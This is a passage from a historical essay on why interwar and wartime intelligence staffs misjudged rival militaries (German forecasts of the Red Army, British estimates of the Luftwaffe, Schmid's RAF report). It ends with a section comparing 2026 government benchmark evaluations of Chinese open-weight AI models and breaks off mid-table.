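Halder noted that the new divisions lacked German standards of arms and equipment and often had poor tactical leaders, which gave him one reason to discount them. However, if the old divisions were all equally strong, 144 new divisions would have made up for the loss of 46 old ones if each had just 32 per cent of an old division's fighting value. If the Germans had really destroyed 89, each new division would have needed 62 per cent.

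The Germans could not match the Soviet rate of replacement. Their army high command began the invasion with 24 divisions in reserve, one-sixth as many as the Soviet Union raised by August. By 3 August Halder had recorded 179,500 casualties, and Megargee writes that at that rate the army would soon run out of replacements.

Soviet losses grew much heavier in the autumn. The Germans took more than 600,000 prisoners around Kiev in September. When they attacked towards Moscow in October, the Red Army lost another million men, including over 685,000 prisoners. The Soviet government put 440,000 civilians to work digging defences outside the capital and sent militia and internal security troops to man them. Despite these defeats, by June 1942 the Red Army had 5.3 million men at the front on Glantz's figures, about twice as many as a year earlier. Germany and its allies had 3.7 million, about as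 many as they had invaded with.

### Tanks and aircraft

German planners expressed Soviet armoured strength as a number of brigades, from which a commander could learn little about how many tanks he would meet or how good they were. Soviet factories had built 15,000 tanks by 1937 and more than 3,000 a year after that. Stalin told an American envoy in July 1941 that the country had owned 24,000 when the war began, a figure that *The World Will Hold Its Breath* considers plausible, although most of the tanks were obsolete or below standard. The Germans invaded with 3,350 tanks and by mid-July had taken about 4,500 Soviet ones in two encirclements, near Minsk and Smolensk.

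Hitler believed that Soviet tanks could not match even the Panzer III, a 24-ton tank with a 50-mm gun. This may have been true of most of them, but the T-34 and the KV were better than anything Germany had built or designed.

| | T-34 | Panzer IV, Germany's heaviest tank |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 28 tons | 25 tons |
| Top speed | 32 mph | 24 mph |
| Gun | long-barrelled 76 mm | short-barrelled 75 mm |

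The KV was slower than the T-34 and twenty tons heavier. Both tanks had sloping armour that only the heaviest German anti-tank weapons could penetrate, and wide tracks that gave them a better grip on mud and snow.

German intelligence had little time to discover these tanks. The Soviet Union built 117 T-34s and 256 KVs in 1940. It built 80 per cent of its T-34s and KVs in the six months before the invasion, and had 1,225 and 639 of them by then. When Hitler signed the directive for Barbarossa in December 1940, fewer than 400 existed. Even an accurate count that winter would have been useless as a forecast, just as German aircraft output in 1934 had been a poor guide to 1935.

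The Germans estimated that the Soviet air force had 8,000 aircraft, 6,000 of them in Europe. On 12 July the German high command announced that it had destroyed 6,233, more than it had thought were in Europe three weeks earlier. The Soviets admitted in communiqués to losing 1,900 over the same period. The German claim was probably inflated, but the estimate was almost certainly too low. Soviet factories had built 17,745 military aircraft since the start of 1939, more than twice the German estimate for the whole air force. Trainers, accidents and losses in Finland are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

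The Germans also underestimated the number of modern fighters, expecting 250 to 300 in Europe. The western districts had 1,540 aircraft of the newest types, which included three types of fighter and the armoured Il-2 ground-attack aircraft. Even if only half of these aircraft were fighters, the Germans had missed more than half of the fighters. The error did little immediate harm because the Germans destroyed much of the Soviet air force on the ground on the first day. But an air force that loses parked aircraft keeps many of its pilots, so it can recover if its factories keep working.

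### Factories in the east

Several German officers had evidence about Soviet factories in the east. Marcks wrote in August 1940 that the industrial areas of Asiatic Russia were not greatly developed, and he expected the fall of Moscow to break Soviet resistance. He showed his plan to General Ernst Köstring, the military attaché in Moscow and the only person in the discussion with an attaché's knowledge of the country. Köstring replied that taking the capital would not be decisive because the Soviet Union had vast industrial resources beyond the Urals, and that the Russians could improvise a transport network without Moscow.

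In November 1940 Göring ordered General Georg Thomas, head of the armed forces' economic office, to study the economics of the invasion. Thomas calculated that if Germany occupied European Russia, excluding the Urals, it would seize 75 per cent of Soviet armament capacity and almost all the factories making precision tools and optical instruments. This estimate was encouraging to anyone who wanted a short war, but it also meant that the Soviet Union would keep a quarter of its armament capacity even if the invasion succeeded completely.

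Soviet arms spending gives an idea of what that quarter was worth. *The World Will Hold Its Breath* puts this spending at the equivalent of $5.0 billion in 1940 and $8.5 billion in 1941, when Germany spent $6.0 billion in each year. A quarter of the 1941 figure is $2.1 billion, about a third of what Germany was spending on all its fronts. The calculation is crude because the 1941 figure includes six months of war and factories cut off from their suppliers produce less. It also assumes that the other factories would still be standing where Thomas had placed them when the Germans arrived.

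The most direct evidence came in the spring of 1941, when the Soviet government let a few Luftwaffe experts visit six aircraft factories in the Urals. The experts reported that large-scale production was under way. According to the Department of the Army, their superiors ignored the report, like every other warning. The Soviet hosts may have meant to impress the visitors, as German hosts had impressed General Vuillemin in 1938. But the report agreed with what Köstring had told Marcks eight months earlier, and the Germans could have compared the two.

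Hitler's directive described the Urals as the last industrial region that the Soviet Union would have left and proposed using the Luftwaffe to neutralise it from the Volga "if necessary". German bombers could therefore attack eastern industry only after the army had won the campaign, and the plan provided no way to neutralise it if the advance stopped short.

### Why the Germans expected a collapse

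German leaders thought the Soviet Union would lose its western armies, be unable to replace them, and then collapse politically. Some of their reasons were sound.

The Germans' best evidence of Soviet weakness was Stalin's purge of the officer corps. He had dismissed, imprisoned or killed tens of thousands of senior officers, and inexperienced men had taken over their posts. Soviet leaders knew that this had weakened the army. After the war with Finland in the winter of 1939–40, they rewrote the training manuals, restored general officers' ranks and reduced the power of political commissars over commanders, but by the end of 1940 the army had only begun to improve. The Soviet side lost a war game in January 1941, and Stalin replaced his chief of the general staff. Hitler exaggerated when he called the Red Army "leaderless", but he was right that it could not recover by spring, as its initial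 defeats in 1941 showed.

The Finnish war was weaker evidence. Marshal Mannerheim, the Finnish commander, compared the Soviet performance to an orchestra whose players could not keep time. But the Red Army learned during the war and won it. It had also been attacking in Finland, whereas it would be defending against Germany. Some German officers recognised this difference. A passage copied into *Quantitative research on demographic measurables and combat effectiveness?*, an online forum thread, describes a German assessment that Soviet soldiers who had fought half-heartedly in Finland would be inspired by defending their own country, and that they were "better in defence than in attack". A planner who accepted this could still expect to outmanoeuvre such soldiers, but had less reason to expect them to give up.

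The memory of 1917 encouraged the German belief that the Soviet government would collapse. The Russian Empire had broken down in revolution during a war with Germany, and Thomas traces the image of the clay colossus to that older view of Russia. But the tsar's government had lasted two and a half years of war, so its fall was a poor precedent for a campaign of ten weeks. Stalin also had ways to hold an army together that the tsar had lacked. The secret police watched officers and men, and posted detachments behind the troops to stop retreats. In mid-July 1941 Stalin restored the commissars' authority to overrule commanders.

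The planners also assumed widespread hostility to Moscow in the Ukraine, the Crimea, the Caucasus and the areas the Soviet Union had just annexed. They had grounds for expecting some, but Germany's own policy made it difficult to exploit, because it gave civilians strong reasons to fear the Germans more than Stalin. Georg Thomas had advised that if the war went on, Germany would benefit only if it solved the transport problem and civilians stayed and cooperated. On 30 March 1941 Hitler told his commanders to fight a war of extermination, and the army planned to feed itself from the occupied land.

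In 1940 the German army defeated France, a strong modern opponent, in weeks, but the campaign did not test it against an opponent with room to retreat and time to raise another army. Glantz puts the German advance in the west at 500 miles deep on a 390-mile front. The objectives of Barbarossa were 1,050 miles deep, and the main front alone was 820 miles wide.

There was no evidence that Slavs were inferior or that Jews controlled the Soviet state, as German officers believed. Megargee asks why officers who served one dictatorship assumed that another would be fragile, and finds no explanation except racism. That is probably too strong, because the purges and Russia's collapse in 1917 were other reasons to expect fragility, and British and American staffs also expected a quick Soviet defeat. But racism helps to explain why German officers treated weak reasons as sufficient. Officers who believed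 that Soviet soldiers were inferior by nature could assume that the Red Army would not learn from the war in Finland and that its new divisions would not matter.

German officers had evidence that the Red Army would fight badly at first and lose enormous numbers of men, which it did. To predict a collapse, they also had to assume that the Soviet Union could not form new armies and that its government would fall after losing the old ones. They had few facts to support either assumption, and Köstring and the Luftwaffe experts had given them facts that contradicted the first.

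They had also tested the plan in a three-stage staff exercise, which General Friedrich Paulus, Halder's deputy, ran in late 1940. In the last stage, the players found that the German army would hardly be strong enough to cover the widening Russian theatre if the Red Army kept fighting. Paulus reported this to Halder. The senior officers' conference that settled on eight to ten weeks took place about a week after the exercise ended.

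### Whether a better estimate would have changed the decision

Hitler decided to attack the Soviet Union before most of these estimates existed. General Alfred Jodl told a group of planners about the decision on 29 July 1940, and Hitler told his generals himself two days later, before Marcks had written his plan. Hitler's main argument was that Britain was holding out in the hope of Soviet and American help, which a count of Soviet divisions could not refute.

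Hitler also did not welcome evidence against the invasion once he had decided on it. He acknowledged the value of Georg Thomas's economic study but left his basic plans unchanged. Admiral Raeder advised him to defeat Britain first, and Göring also argued against the attack. The army resisted him less. Stahel, in *Operation Barbarossa and Germany's Defeat in the East*, credits the historian Ernst Klink with showing that the army had begun planning an invasion before Hitler ordered it to. Foreign Armies East therefore reported to officers who already considered the campaign feasible, so its estimates were likely to fit the policy even without pressure from Hitler.

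There are two reasons to think a better estimate might have mattered. First, Hitler could respond to practical evidence when a senior officer pressed it. He had initially wanted to attack in autumn 1940 but postponed when Field Marshal Keitel, the head of the armed forces high command, showed him that Polish roads and railways could not support the concentration of troops. Second, he had said that the campaign made sense only if Germany smashed the Soviet Union in one blow. A credible forecast of 144 new Soviet divisions in six weeks would have called into question whether Germany could do so.

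Better intelligence on T-34 production and the factories in the Urals would have shown Hitler that the Soviet Union was growing stronger, but he might have taken this as a reason to attack before it was ready. He expected Germany to be at a peak in the spring of 1941 and the Red Army to be at a low point. Stalin privately wanted another eighteen months to two years to finish rearming.

A better estimate would have been more likely to change the preparations. German war production in 1941 stayed at its 1940 level. Eleven days before the invasion, Hitler issued a directive for the period after victory that would keep sixty divisions in the Soviet Union and withdraw the rest by late autumn. Planners who expected a second Soviet army would have had a strong case for more replacements, larger reserves and winter supplies. It is doubtful that Germany could have provided them while also fighting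 Britain.

August gives a rough test of what a corrected figure could do, because Halder then had the count of 360 divisions and understood its meaning. On 6 August Colonel Walter Warlimont, on the armed forces staff, had already written that Germany would not reach its final objectives that year, and by 1 September Hitler had approved an assessment that allowed for war in the east in 1942. Stahel argues that the German offensive had failed by the middle of August. If he is right, the better number arrived too late to save the offensive, but it could still have persuaded Halder to limit the damage. Halder went on pressing for an attack on Moscow. By November the average infantry division was at 65 per cent of its strength and the armoured divisions were at 35 per cent, yet the army's leaders were still sure that the Soviet Union was close to exhaustion.

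## Which explanations survive a comparison of the cases

In June 1940 British Air Intelligence estimated that Germany had 7,000 reserve aircraft, about seven times the true number. By the end of that year German officers had concluded that they could beat the Red Army in ten weeks. Historians have offered six explanations for errors like these: worst-case assumptions, mirror-imaging, national stereotypes, policy fit, the rival's secrecy and the low standing of intelligence staffs. Anyone who starts from a known error can usually find one that fits. A harder test is to state in which direction each explanation should bias an estimate, and then check that prediction against all three national cases.

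### The direction each explanation predicts

Worst-case assumptions can only make an estimate too high. They fit the rise in the daily bomb tonnage that Britain expected from Germany, but not the British forecasts of 1934 and 1935, which allowed too little for German growth, or the low estimates of Japan and the Soviet Union. The low estimates of Japan are a problem even if officers assume the worst only when they feel exposed to attack, as they did in London. The garrisons of Singapore and the Philippines were exposed too, and the range of Japanese aircraft still surprised them.

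Mirror-imaging pulls an estimate towards the analyst's own side, so the direction of the error depends on which side has more of the thing he is estimating. Let *R* be the rival's true level, *O* his own side's level, and *m* the weight he gives to his own side's example:

estimate = (1 − *m*) × *R* + *m* × *O*

The error is then *m* × (*O* − *R*). The RAF's 1936 programme aimed for reserves equal to 225 per cent of front-line strength. On Cox's figures, German reserves in June 1940 were about 50 per cent of the front line. Air Intelligence put them at 140 per cent, roughly halfway between that figure and the RAF's target. The estimate probably fell so close to the midpoint partly by luck, but the error was in the expected direction. In 1935 the Air Staff had instead underestimated German growth, when it assumed that the German air force would expand only as fast as the RAF thought prudent.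 American engineers also underestimated Japanese fighters and torpedoes when they judged them by their own.

Mirror-imaging can account for both high and low estimates. Its weakness is that a historian who already knows the error can choose which feature of the analyst's own side to blame for it. The explanation is convincing for the Zero, because American engineers objected that they would never have built so light a fighter. It is only plausible for Soviet mobilisation, because although Germany could not have raised 144 divisions in six weeks, the planners' figures don't show that they reasoned from German experience.

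If contempt for the Japanese or for Slavs explained the errors, every part of the estimates should have been too low, but some parts were accurate. An American report of July 1937, which Pyke quotes, wrongly complained of a "dearth of local inventive ability" in Japan's aircraft industry but correctly identified its other weaknesses. German officers counted Soviet formations near the frontier to within a few per cent but misjudged how long the Red Army would fight. Stereotypes seem to have mattered most when officers had to judge inventiveness, skill or endurance, and least when they could count forces. A belief in German efficiency could explain high estimates of the Luftwaffe, but it should also have raised the forecasts of 1934.

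Policy fit can also push estimates in either direction, down when a staff is planning an attack and up when a service wants money. The German estimates of the Red Army fit this pattern well. The British ones fit it badly, because the RAF stood to gain from high figures, yet in 1935 its Air Staff told the Cabinet that it was exaggerating German strength. Ministers may have been more selective. One reviewer of Wark's book says that Chamberlain used intelligence merely to support his preconceptions, but that concerns how he read estimates, not how officers wrote them. American war plans assumed, correctly, that Japan was industrially weak, but they did not depend on its aircraft being copies.

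Secrecy can explain the size of the errors but not whether estimates were too high or too low. It predicts larger errors where analysts can see less, and the three cases support that prediction. The Germans found nearly all the Soviet formations within range of their listening stations and just over half of those beyond it. American estimates of Japanese air power got worse as Japan closed its bases. The Japanese fleet's exercises had always been closed, and Pyke considers estimates of the fleet mediocre throughout.

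The same American services did better where they had good contacts. According to Forest's *A Balanced View of Military Intelligence during the Interwar Years* (2003), Mahnken found that talented attachés with close ties to German officers obtained some of Germany's most closely held secrets. But American intelligence never properly understood German air doctrine, so access did not guarantee a good estimate.

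If the low standing of intelligence officers causes errors, their reports should drift towards what commanders want, or commanders should ignore them. The Bureau of Ordnance's rejection of the torpedo report fits this pattern, and so does the position of Foreign Armies East, which served planners who already considered the invasion feasible. Britain's Air Intelligence does not fit, because its estimates were far too high even though it was independent. It was a separate directorate whose head ranked equal with the director of plans, and Cox notes that it frequently criticised the Air Staff's strategy.

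| Explanation | Error it predicts | Britain on the Luftwaffe | Britain and the US on Japan | Germany on the Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case assumption | Too high | Fits from 1936, not before | Does not fit | Does not fit |
| Mirror-imaging | Towards one's own side's level | Fits low forecasts and high reserves | Fits the Zero and the oxygen torpedo | Plausible, but undocumented |
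| National stereotype | In the direction of the belief | No clear prediction | Fits skill and invention, not industry | Fits endurance, not the frontier count |
| Policy fit | Towards what plans require | Fits ministers better than officers | Weak | Fits |
| Secrecy | Larger, in either direction | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Low standing of intelligence | Towards commanders' wishes | Does not fit | Fits the torpedo report | Fits in part |

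Secrecy fits every case partly because it predicts less than the other explanations. It can explain why estimates were badly wrong, but not why they were too low for Japan and too high for Germany.

### Why no single bias is enough

Much the same British offices first underestimated German rearmament and then overestimated it. British attitudes to Germans and the rank of Air Intelligence can't by themselves explain the change, because neither reversed in the meantime.

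The evidence available to British analysts did change. Once German officers stopped talking freely, the analysts relied more on assumptions, which by then were about what a large, hostile bomber force might do to London.

The explanations therefore work better together than as alternatives. An analyst's starting assumption, whether it comes from his own service or from a belief about a people, sets the direction of the error. The rival's secrecy determines how wrong the estimate can become before evidence corrects it. Organisation and policy affect how long the error lasts once better evidence arrives. The US Navy had the essential fact about the oxygen torpedo for about three years without using it, whereas Air Intelligence revised its estimate of bomb tonnage soon after decrypted signals gave it reason to.

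A combination of this kind is flexible enough to fit almost anything, so it needs testing on cases that did not suggest it.

### The Soviet Union seen from London and Washington

British and American staffs also expected Germany to beat the Soviet Union quickly. The day after the invasion, Henry Stimson, the American Secretary of War, wrote to President Roosevelt that his military advisers expected Germany to need between one and three months. German planners had allowed eight to ten weeks, which is within that range.

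An officer could predict a Soviet collapse without accepting Nazi doctrine. Observers in all three countries knew about Stalin's purges, the Red Army's failures in Finland and the speed of France's defeat, but had little information about the Soviet interior. They relied on the same few public events, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasts would be.

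The comparison does not entirely rule out national stereotypes as an explanation, because British and American officers could hold a low opinion of Russians without being Nazis. It counts more clearly against policy fit. Britain had been fighting Germany with few allies for a year and had good reason to hope that the Red Army would last, so wishful thinking should have produced a high estimate. But officers who did not want to give scarce weapons to a new ally had a motive for a low one. Policy fit can therefore explain either result, which makes it hard to test without evidence of what a particular officer wanted.

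Nazi doctrine probably had more influence on how Germany used the forecast than on the forecast itself. If the American officers were wrong, their government could change its supply plans, but the German army had committed itself to a campaign with few replacements.

### Josef Schmid and the RAF

The Luftwaffe is a more direct test of the low-standing explanation. Its intelligence department belonged to the operations staff, and operations officers often wrote the assessments themselves, starting from what the Luftwaffe intended to do. Intelligence officers also had to handle troop welfare, propaganda and censorship. The department's head, Colonel Josef Schmid, had worked for several years in Göring's ministerial office. Cox says he was known for embellishing his reports to make them more acceptable to Göring.

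Schmid's assessment of the RAF, dated 16 July 1940, survives in full. *Luftwaffe Air Intelligence During the Battle of Britain* reprints it with a commentary that relies heavily on the same research as Cox. Schmid multiplied fifty fighter squadrons by eighteen aircraft to get 900, and assumed 75 per cent could fly. Cox considers the 900 about 30 per cent too high, which puts the true figure near 690.

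| RAF fighters, summer 1940 | Schmid's figure | Actual figure (Cox) | Estimate ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-line strength | 900 | about 690 (arithmetic) | 1.3 |
| Serviceable | 675 | 622 | 1.1 |
| Monthly output | 180–300 | 450–500 | 0.4–0.7 |

Schmid's mistake resembles the one Air Intelligence made with the Staffel. If he had the number of squadrons right, each held about fourteen aircraft on average, not the eighteen he assumed. He also set serviceability too low, since 622 of the 690 fighters, or 90 per cent, were ready to fly. The two errors largely cancelled, so his count of fighters ready to fly was only 9 per cent too high.

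He was much more wrong about Britain's ability to replace its losses. He expected British output to fall, but between July and September the factories delivered at least 1,350 fighters. That was 450 more than his highest monthly rate would have produced, and the excess equalled half the first-line strength he had credited to the RAF. He also called the RAF's higher command inflexible and left out radar, although the Luftwaffe's own signals service had detected it. In August, after learning that controllers directed British fighters by radio, he concluded that the fighters were tied to their stations. He therefore predicted that a massed attack would meet only light opposition, but radar operators found massed formations easier to track.

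Subordination to the operations staff can explain why Schmid concluded that the Luftwaffe was clearly superior and could win that year, but it can't explain the whole report. An officer who only wanted to please Göring would not have overstated the RAF's strength by some 200 fighters, or reported that it had no difficulty finding men when a shortage of trained pilots was Dowding's worst problem.

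Pinhorn (2020) writes in *Unrealistic expectations* that Schmid, in his earlier study of Britain, put the RAF at only 200 front-line fighters when it had more than 600. That study dates from the first half of 1939, but the larger number appears to be from 1940, so the comparison may exaggerate the error. For July 1940, the 900 in Schmid's own text is the safer figure.

The 1939 study is also evidence against the idea that intelligence officers only needed more attention from their superiors. Göring commissioned it himself and appointed senior officers, including Hans Jeschonnek, the Luftwaffe's chief of staff, who worked with civilian experts. The group met once or twice a week and cooperated well by the standards of later German studies. It still concluded that Britain was very vulnerable to air attack, although German bombers could not reach most of the critical targets. Felmy's exercises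 in May of that year showed the opposite. After he wrote another critical report at the start of the war, Hitler had him removed from his command.

Both air forces also overestimated enemy losses because they believed their own pilots. From 12 to 19 August the Germans claimed 644 British aircraft but destroyed 141, a ratio of 4.6 to 1. From 8 to 16 August the British counted 501 German aircraft as definitely destroyed, but the true loss was 283, a ratio of 1.8 to 1. Air Intelligence had the higher standing but made the same kind of mistake. The Germans exaggerated more, but they were fighting over enemy territory and could not inspect wreckage.

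The German error did more damage. At a conference in The Hague in early September, Kesselring maintained that Fighter Command was finished, while Hugo Sperrle, who commanded the other main air fleet, thought it had 1,000 aircraft. Kesselring prevailed, and the Luftwaffe shifted its attacks to London, which relieved the airfields Britain most needed for its defence. Cox infers that poor intelligence is more likely to ruin an offensive than a defence, because an attacker has to find the enemy's weak points. German estimates may therefore look worse than British ones partly because Germany was attacking.

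### A sound conclusion from inflated totals

In the winter of 1941–42, American analysts at the Office of the Coordinator of Information, a forerunner of the CIA, studied whether supply problems had held back the German army in Russia. They finished a 166-page report in March 1942. The CIA's *The Eastern Front at the Turning Point* later compared their figures with Halder's diary and other German evidence.

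The analysts had very little to go on. They reconstructed the campaign partly from the *New York Times*, and nobody in the US Army's ordnance branch could tell them how much ammunition different kinds of fighting consumed. Their method had four main steps:

1. They divided the campaign into eight periods and the front into three sectors, and estimated how many divisions of each type had fought there.
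2. They sorted each division's days into seven kinds of action, from inactivity to heavy fighting.
3. They multiplied those days by the tons of food, fuel, ammunition and other supplies that a division needed in each kind of action.
4. They estimated how many trains the captured railways could run, and compared the tonnage those trains could carry with the tonnage the army needed.

They concluded that the Germans had suffered temporary and local shortages but no general one, and that lulls in the fighting meant the army was building up supplies for its next attack. The CIA article accepts this, although it calls the forecast for 1942 only "a weak nod in the right direction". The individual figures were often far from the German ones.

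| German army in Russia, 1941 | American estimate | German evidence | Estimate ÷ evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divisions at the start | 195 | 141 | 1.4 |
| Tanks in an armoured division | 430 | 210 | 2.0 |
| Cars and trucks at the start | 374,000 | 500,000 | 0.7 |
| Ammunition used, tons a day, August | 66,082 | 8,220 | 8.0 |
| Fuel needed, tons a day, September | about 6,525 | 11,100 | 0.6 |
| Supply trains a day | 275 | 59 (September) | 4.7 |

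The conclusion survived because it depended on the ratio between what the railways could carry and what the army needed. The analysts had inflated both by a factor of four or five, so the ratio was nearly right. This may not have been pure luck, since they knew that the Germans had reached the outskirts of Moscow, and a calculation that gave the army only a fifth of the supplies it needed would have been obviously wrong. The same figures would have misled anyone who needed the actual quantities, such as an officer deciding how many trains to bomb.

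The analysts could reach such totals without assuming the worst. They adapted the US Army's rates of ammunition use to German weapons, assumed that the surviving divisions stayed at full strength, and multiplied the figures together. Four factors that are each 50 per cent too high produce a total about five times the true figure, because 1.5⁴ is 5.1. Borrowing the American rates was a form of mirror-imaging. Here it helped to push an American estimate up, whereas a year earlier mirror-imaging had pushed estimates of Japanese weapons down.

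Halder's post-war editing of his diary is less of a problem here, because he had little reason to alter the number of trains.

### What the general accounts add

Ernest May's *Knowing One's Enemies* (1984) collects studies of intelligence before both world wars. According to Charlie Hall's review of its sequel, *The Image of the Enemy* (edited by Paul Maddrell, 2015), May's main finding was that agencies usually understand an enemy's resources better than its intentions, or "proclivities". The Air Ministry's good count and poor forecast of 1934 support this finding, because the forecast depended on decisions that Hitler had not yet made.

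The Soviet case fits May's distinction less well, because the ability to raise new divisions is a resource that the Germans missed. The distinction probably works best for existing forces that outsiders can see. Hall describes a later case in which the difficulty was reversed, where jihadist groups published their aims online but American agencies struggled to discover what the groups could do.

The evidence in May's volume also fits poorly with the idea that intelligence staffs are naturally pessimistic. Rasor summarises the volume as showing that Britain underestimated Japan and Germany's forces in general but exaggerated the German air threat. Michael Barnhart's chapter on Japanese intelligence calls its work "best case" analysis.

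Robert Jervis, in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), explains that evidence often fails to change an estimate because people interpret new information through what they already believe. They have to do this, since a report from an unfamiliar source is hard to judge without some idea of what is likely. An officer who doubts one surprising report may be reasoning well, but he goes wrong when he explains away each new report separately without considering what they imply together, as American observers did with the G3M and B5N.

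Jervis also argues that governments tend to exaggerate how far other states' actions are aimed at them. Group Captain Elmhirst's belief, as the Germans broke into France, that they wanted bases for attacking England fits this pattern. But the tendency explains errors about intentions, and is little help in predicting whether Elmhirst would count too many bombers.

Mahnken studied nine cases of American intelligence on Japan, Germany and Britain to learn which foreign innovations get noticed. Forest reports that he found three tendencies. Intelligence agencies were more likely to monitor established weapons than to search for new ones. They noticed small improvements to weapons proven in war more easily than untested technology or doctrine. They also recognised innovations more easily in fields that their own services were exploring. The Americans missed much about German missiles, but their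 observations of Japanese landings in China influenced the design of their own landing craft.

The oxygen torpedo fits the last tendency, since the US Navy had none in service and thought oxygen too dangerous. The Zero fits less easily, because it was an improved version of a familiar type of weapon and had already fought in China. American officers still disbelieved the good reports they received on it. Similarly, Germany had radar and its signals service found the British stations, yet Schmid left them out. Mahnken's tendencies are better at explaining whether somebody notices a weapon than whether his superiors believe his report.

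Williamson Murray and Allan Millett's *Calculations* deals with net assessment, which means judging one's own forces and the enemy's together. According to the Pritzker Military Museum & Library's page on it, the book examines how the seven main belligerents judged their own and their enemies' military capacity, and how those judgements influenced decisions to go to war. Net assessment catches errors that even a perfect count of the enemy would not reveal. In Felmy's exercises and Paulus's staff game, German officers tested their own plans against distance, training and reserves. Both gave a better warning than the intelligence reports did, without any new secret information about Britain or the Soviet Union.

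### What corrected the estimates

The historical evidence on remedies comes from before-and-after comparisons, not experiments. Air Intelligence cut its estimate of German bomb tonnage in July 1940 after receiving both questions from Lindemann and new evidence from codebreakers, so it is impossible to say how much the questions would have achieved alone.

The American supply analysts had no opponent like Lindemann, but they kept working on the problem. Within a few months they had cut their estimate of ammunition consumption by about 60 per cent. If that cut applied evenly to the August figure, the new estimate was still more than three times too high.

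Adding more agencies may not improve estimates. Benjamin Fischer's chapter in *The Image of the Enemy* credits the number of American agencies with reducing groupthink about the Soviet Union during the Cold War. But Germany had more than a dozen intelligence agencies outside its armed forces in 1940, and ten bodies evaluated information on radar. They hoarded what they knew, and their reports were brought together only at the top. In Britain, a single prisoner interrogation might go out in forty copies. The difference was whether analysts could see and challenge each other's evidence.

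Close relations with leaders carry a risk too. Maddrell, replying to Hall, says that American analysts in the 1970s got on so well with their government that they adopted its support for détente, the easing of tension with Moscow. West German leaders avoided that problem but created another by paying little attention to their intelligence services.

### Famous failures and hindsight

A sceptic would be partly right to object that historians chose these cases because the estimates failed and already knew the outcome when they looked for causes. Belt (2020), in *Dorwart's History of the Office of Naval Intelligence, 1865–1945*, observes that the literature on that office is largely critical, and it covers missed weapons more than routine reports that proved correct.

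Failures alone can't show that a bias causes failure, because the bias may be just as common among successes. Suppose an archive holds 100 estimates, of which 20 failed, and 12 of the failures involved mirror-imaging. If 48 of the 80 successes also involved it, then 12 of the 60 mirror-imaged estimates failed, or 20 per cent, the same rate as for the other estimates. If only 16 of the successes involved it, the failure rate was 43 per cent with mirror-imaging and 11 per cent without. Pyke's finding that mirror-imaging also produced some reasonable estimates of the Japanese navy shows that the successes need counting too.

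Three national cases are also too few to separate six explanations. If each explanation had an even chance of predicting the direction of error in any one case by luck, it would fit all three cases one time in eight. The chance that at least one of the six would fit all three is 1 − (7/8)⁶, or about 55 per cent. With ten independent cases, the chance that at least one would fit them all falls to about 0.6 per cent.

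The control cases help a little in testing the explanations, because one of them reached a sound conclusion and Schmid's count of serviceable fighters was close. Comparing parts of the same estimate helps more, because Schmid's report and the American supply study each contain some figures that are too high and others that are too low, although the writers' prejudices, superiors and general sources were the same throughout each document. These comparisons also don't depend on who won the war.

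Hindsight also affects what counts as an error. If Moscow had fallen in October 1941, the American forecast of one to three months would look only slightly optimistic, although the evidence behind it in June would have been the same. The choice of which outcome to judge an estimate by matters too. The historian Greg Kennedy considers the overall assessment of Japanese air power correct because he judges it by Japan's ability to sustain a long war, not by the first months of fighting.

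A fair sample would be drawn from the archive rather than from known disasters. A historian might take every quarterly estimate that several staffs produced over a decade, including estimates of countries they never fought, and record each part of capability separately. The historian would also need the rival's own figures for the same date and the definitions and conditions the analyst attached. One group of readers could then look for signs of each bias without knowing how the estimate turned out, while another scored its accuracy. Where two offices assessed the same rival at the same time, as the Foreign Office and the Air Ministry did from 1934, the sample should include both. The rival's secrecy would be largely the same for each, so differences in method would be easier to see.

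## Measuring how far apart rival AI developers are

In the summer of 2026, two governments tested the same foreign AI model within weeks of each other, which is close to the comparison historians would like to have for the 1930s. The model was GLM-5.2, a large language model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released on 16 June. It was open-weight, meaning anyone could download its trained parameters and run it, as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) both did. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found it about as capable overall as an American model six months older. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) covered only cyberattacks and put it four to seven months behind the frontier.

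Both offices were estimating a capability lag, the time one developer or country takes to match a level of AI performance another has already reached. They had an advantage that no interwar staff had. CAISI could run the rival's published model on its own servers and test it on any task it chose, whereas Air Intelligence identified German bombers by their radio call signs and had to guess what the aircraft could do.

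### How an outsider gets a score

Testers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. To test GLM-5.2, CAISI downloaded the parameters from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, rather than using Z.ai's paid service. It used the settings that Z.ai recommends and a compressed version of the model, because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its customers. It then checked its set-up by reproducing two scores that Z.ai had published, one on science questions and one on competition mathematics. Set-up can affect scores; on the mathematics benchmarks, GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 per cent lower without a prompt that Z.ai supplies.

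The American developers OpenAI and Anthropic keep the parameters of their leading models private. Outsiders have to pay to send each task through an interface the developer controls. They see only the version the developer offers, usually with safeguards that block dangerous requests, so their tests of hacking skill partly measure refusals. CAISI tested several American models with these outer safeguards switched off, which the public can't do.

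Testers sometimes have even less to work with. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI had announced Kimi K3 but not yet published its parameters, which were due a few days later. The two institutes could run only selected tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. Their estimate of its overall cyber capability has a wide margin of error because it rests on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on that benchmark and GLM-5.2 scored 24. Two weeks earlier, CAISI had scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4 on the same benchmark, so differences of two or three points may mean little.

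The easiest method is to read the scores developers publish, but developers choose which benchmarks to report. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks for Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8, a model seven weeks older, on 30 of them. The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, points out that 24 of the 35 tested vision or the use of software tools, and that none tested cyberattacks, biology or work with very long documents.

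The effect of that choice is clearest for DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model of April 2026. By DeepSeek's own figures, it was about level with American models released two months earlier, but CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, so it did not dispute that figure. Most of the disagreement was on other benchmarks. CAISI had committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the tests on which DeepSeek did badly.

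| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
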